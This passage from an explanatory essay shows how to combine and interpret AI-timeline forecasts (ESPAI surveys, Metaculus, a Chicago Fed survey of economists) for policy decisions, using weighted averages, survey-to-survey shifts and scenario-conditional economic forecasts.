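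80,000 Hours illustrates this reasoning with an analogy in which 30% of experts say your airplane is going to explode. You would not ignore them because the other 70% disagreed. The analogy works well for precautions with small downsides, such as missing a flight. But halting AI development would delay whatever benefits AI would have brought, and that loss counts against halting.

In their November debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. According to Patel, they agreed that the difference was not huge and that society needs a workable plan either way. They might still disagree about a policy that is worth adopting only if the chance is above 40%.

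### Averaging with a chosen weight

Some decisions require a single probability, such as one a pension fund may need for its projections. The simplest approach is to take a weighted average of the survey's answer and an estimate from other evidence, and to repeat the calculation for each question wording.

Suppose the other evidence suggests a 40% chance of full automation by 2043. With a survey weight of 0.2, the lowest answer gives

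0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 40% = 32%,

and the highest gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 40% = 42%. With a weight of 0.5, the results are 21% and 45%. The gap between the results is the survey weight multiplied by the 48 points that separate the two wordings, so giving the survey more weight also makes the answer more sensitive to its wording.

Using the geometric mean of odds instead, with the same weights, makes a big difference at the low end.

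| Survey weight | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% to 42% | 25% to 42% |
| 0.5 | 21% to 45% | 10% to 45% |

The ranges show whether a disagreement about weights would change a decision. Suppose a project makes sense only if the combined probability is above 30%. Someone who averages probabilities and gives the survey a weight of 0.2 will support the project under every wording, but for someone who gives it a weight of 0.5, the answer depends on the wording. If the project needs only 15%, both will support it under every wording.

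Analysts can easily make the mistake of combining forecasts of different events, such as a superhuman AI researcher and full automation, or of counting the survey twice. For example, if the 40% comes from a forecaster who had already given ESPAI a weight of 0.25, adding the survey at a weight of 0.2 gives it a total weight of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

### Watching the change instead of the date

A survey question that produces dates that are too early or too late may still show a change of opinion, as long as its wording stays the same. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high still shows whether you have gained weight.

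The shift from 2022 to 2023 is a good test because both surveys included both ESPAI questions. The expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for machines that can do every occupation fell from about 142 years to 93. The second wait was almost four times as long as the first in each survey, but both fell by about 35%.

The method works less well for 2016 to 2022, when the wait for tasks fell from 45 years to 37 but the wait for occupations rose from 120 years to about 142. Few people answered the occupation question in either year, so chance may explain the disagreement. It is sensible to treat a shift as real only when it appears under both wordings in large samples.

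Forecasts can shift between surveys because the respondents changed, even if the wording stayed the same. The 2023 survey added four publication venues to the two that AI Impacts had used before, and authors at the new venues might have expected earlier dates all along. Comparing only NeurIPS and ICML authors in both years would remove that possibility.

Even a genuine shift in survey forecasts may reflect evidence that people have already taken into account. 80,000 Hours interprets the 13-year change in the HLMI date as a sign that ChatGPT surprised researchers as much as everyone else. An official who had already revised a forecast because of ChatGPT should not revise it again because the survey moved. The survey is more useful for checking the size of the first revision. If thousands of researchers cut their expected wait by a third, an official who cut it by 5% or by 90% should have a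 reason for the difference.

Metaculus forecasts can be checked more often than expert surveys. In 2020, the median forecast put general AI 50 years away. In February 2026 the median date was 2033, two years later than it had been a year earlier, but within months it moved up to November 2030. A reader who checked only once a year could have missed that reversal.

### Forecasts that need no date

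Documents written for policymakers and general readers do not always keep the wording of the surveys they cite. The 2026 RAND report gives both ESPAI dates but describes full automation as requiring adoption, although the survey question excluded it. The survey defined HLMI as AI that does every task better *and* more cheaply than people, but 80,000 Hours writes "better or more cheaply", which would include AI that is cheaper but worse.

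A working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago largely avoids the problem. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, cite ESPAI in their introduction as an example of research on AI capabilities, without giving its dates or wording. They do not need them, because they asked people what would happen to the US economy if AI progressed at a given speed. (The paper carries the usual notice that the views are the authors' and not the bank's.)

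The survey covered economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents first forecast growth, employment and inequality without any assumption about AI. They then repeated the forecasts for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios that LEAP also uses, and said how likely each scenario was. On average, the economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

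The median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts by government agencies and private forecasters. The economists expected that, if AI progress is rapid, growth would be 3.5% a year, the share of adults who work or look for work would fall from 62% now to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth. Experts as a whole attributed about half of the fall in participation, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

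With such figures, a policymaker can try different probabilities for the scenario and see how much they change the forecast. Suppose growth would be 2.3% without rapid progress, a number invented for this example. A 4% chance of rapid progress gives expected growth of 0.04 × 3.5% + 0.96 × 2.3%, or about 2.35%. A 33% chance gives 2.7%. An eightfold difference in the probability, about as much as the ambiguous wording of LEAP's scenario question allows, changes the growth forecast by only about a third of a percentage point. A budget office could accept that uncertainty, though an agency responsible for unemployment insurance might not.

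Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from when they expected such AI to arrive. If that is right, most of the disagreement would remain even with a perfect forecast of the date. Studying how quickly firms adopt new systems, or what displaced workers do next, would be more useful than refining the date.

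Other forecasters give very different answers to the conditional question. On Metaculus, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, with a middle range from 3.4% to 11.6%. The median forecast for the share of the US population in work is 39.7%. These figures are not directly comparable with the economists', because only about 30 people answered each question and AGI is a more demanding condition than rapid progress by 2030. They do show that forecasters can still disagree widely about a scenario's effects when they don't have to predict its date.

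A government can also make policy conditional in the same way. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person up to five days. Officials could draft a retraining program now and start it when an independent tester confirms that AI has reached that level. Of the economists in the Chicago Fed survey, 71.8% supported retraining aimed at workers affected by AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income, and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. Retraining would therefore be the easiest of the three to agree on in advance.

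Respondents who think rapid progress is almost impossible have to make forecasts for a world they don't expect, and the economists' forecasts for the rapid-progress scenario were much more scattered than their unconditional ones. All three scenarios also describe AI in 2030, so a government that wants to prepare for AGI in 2040 would need forecasts for a scenario that this survey didn't include.
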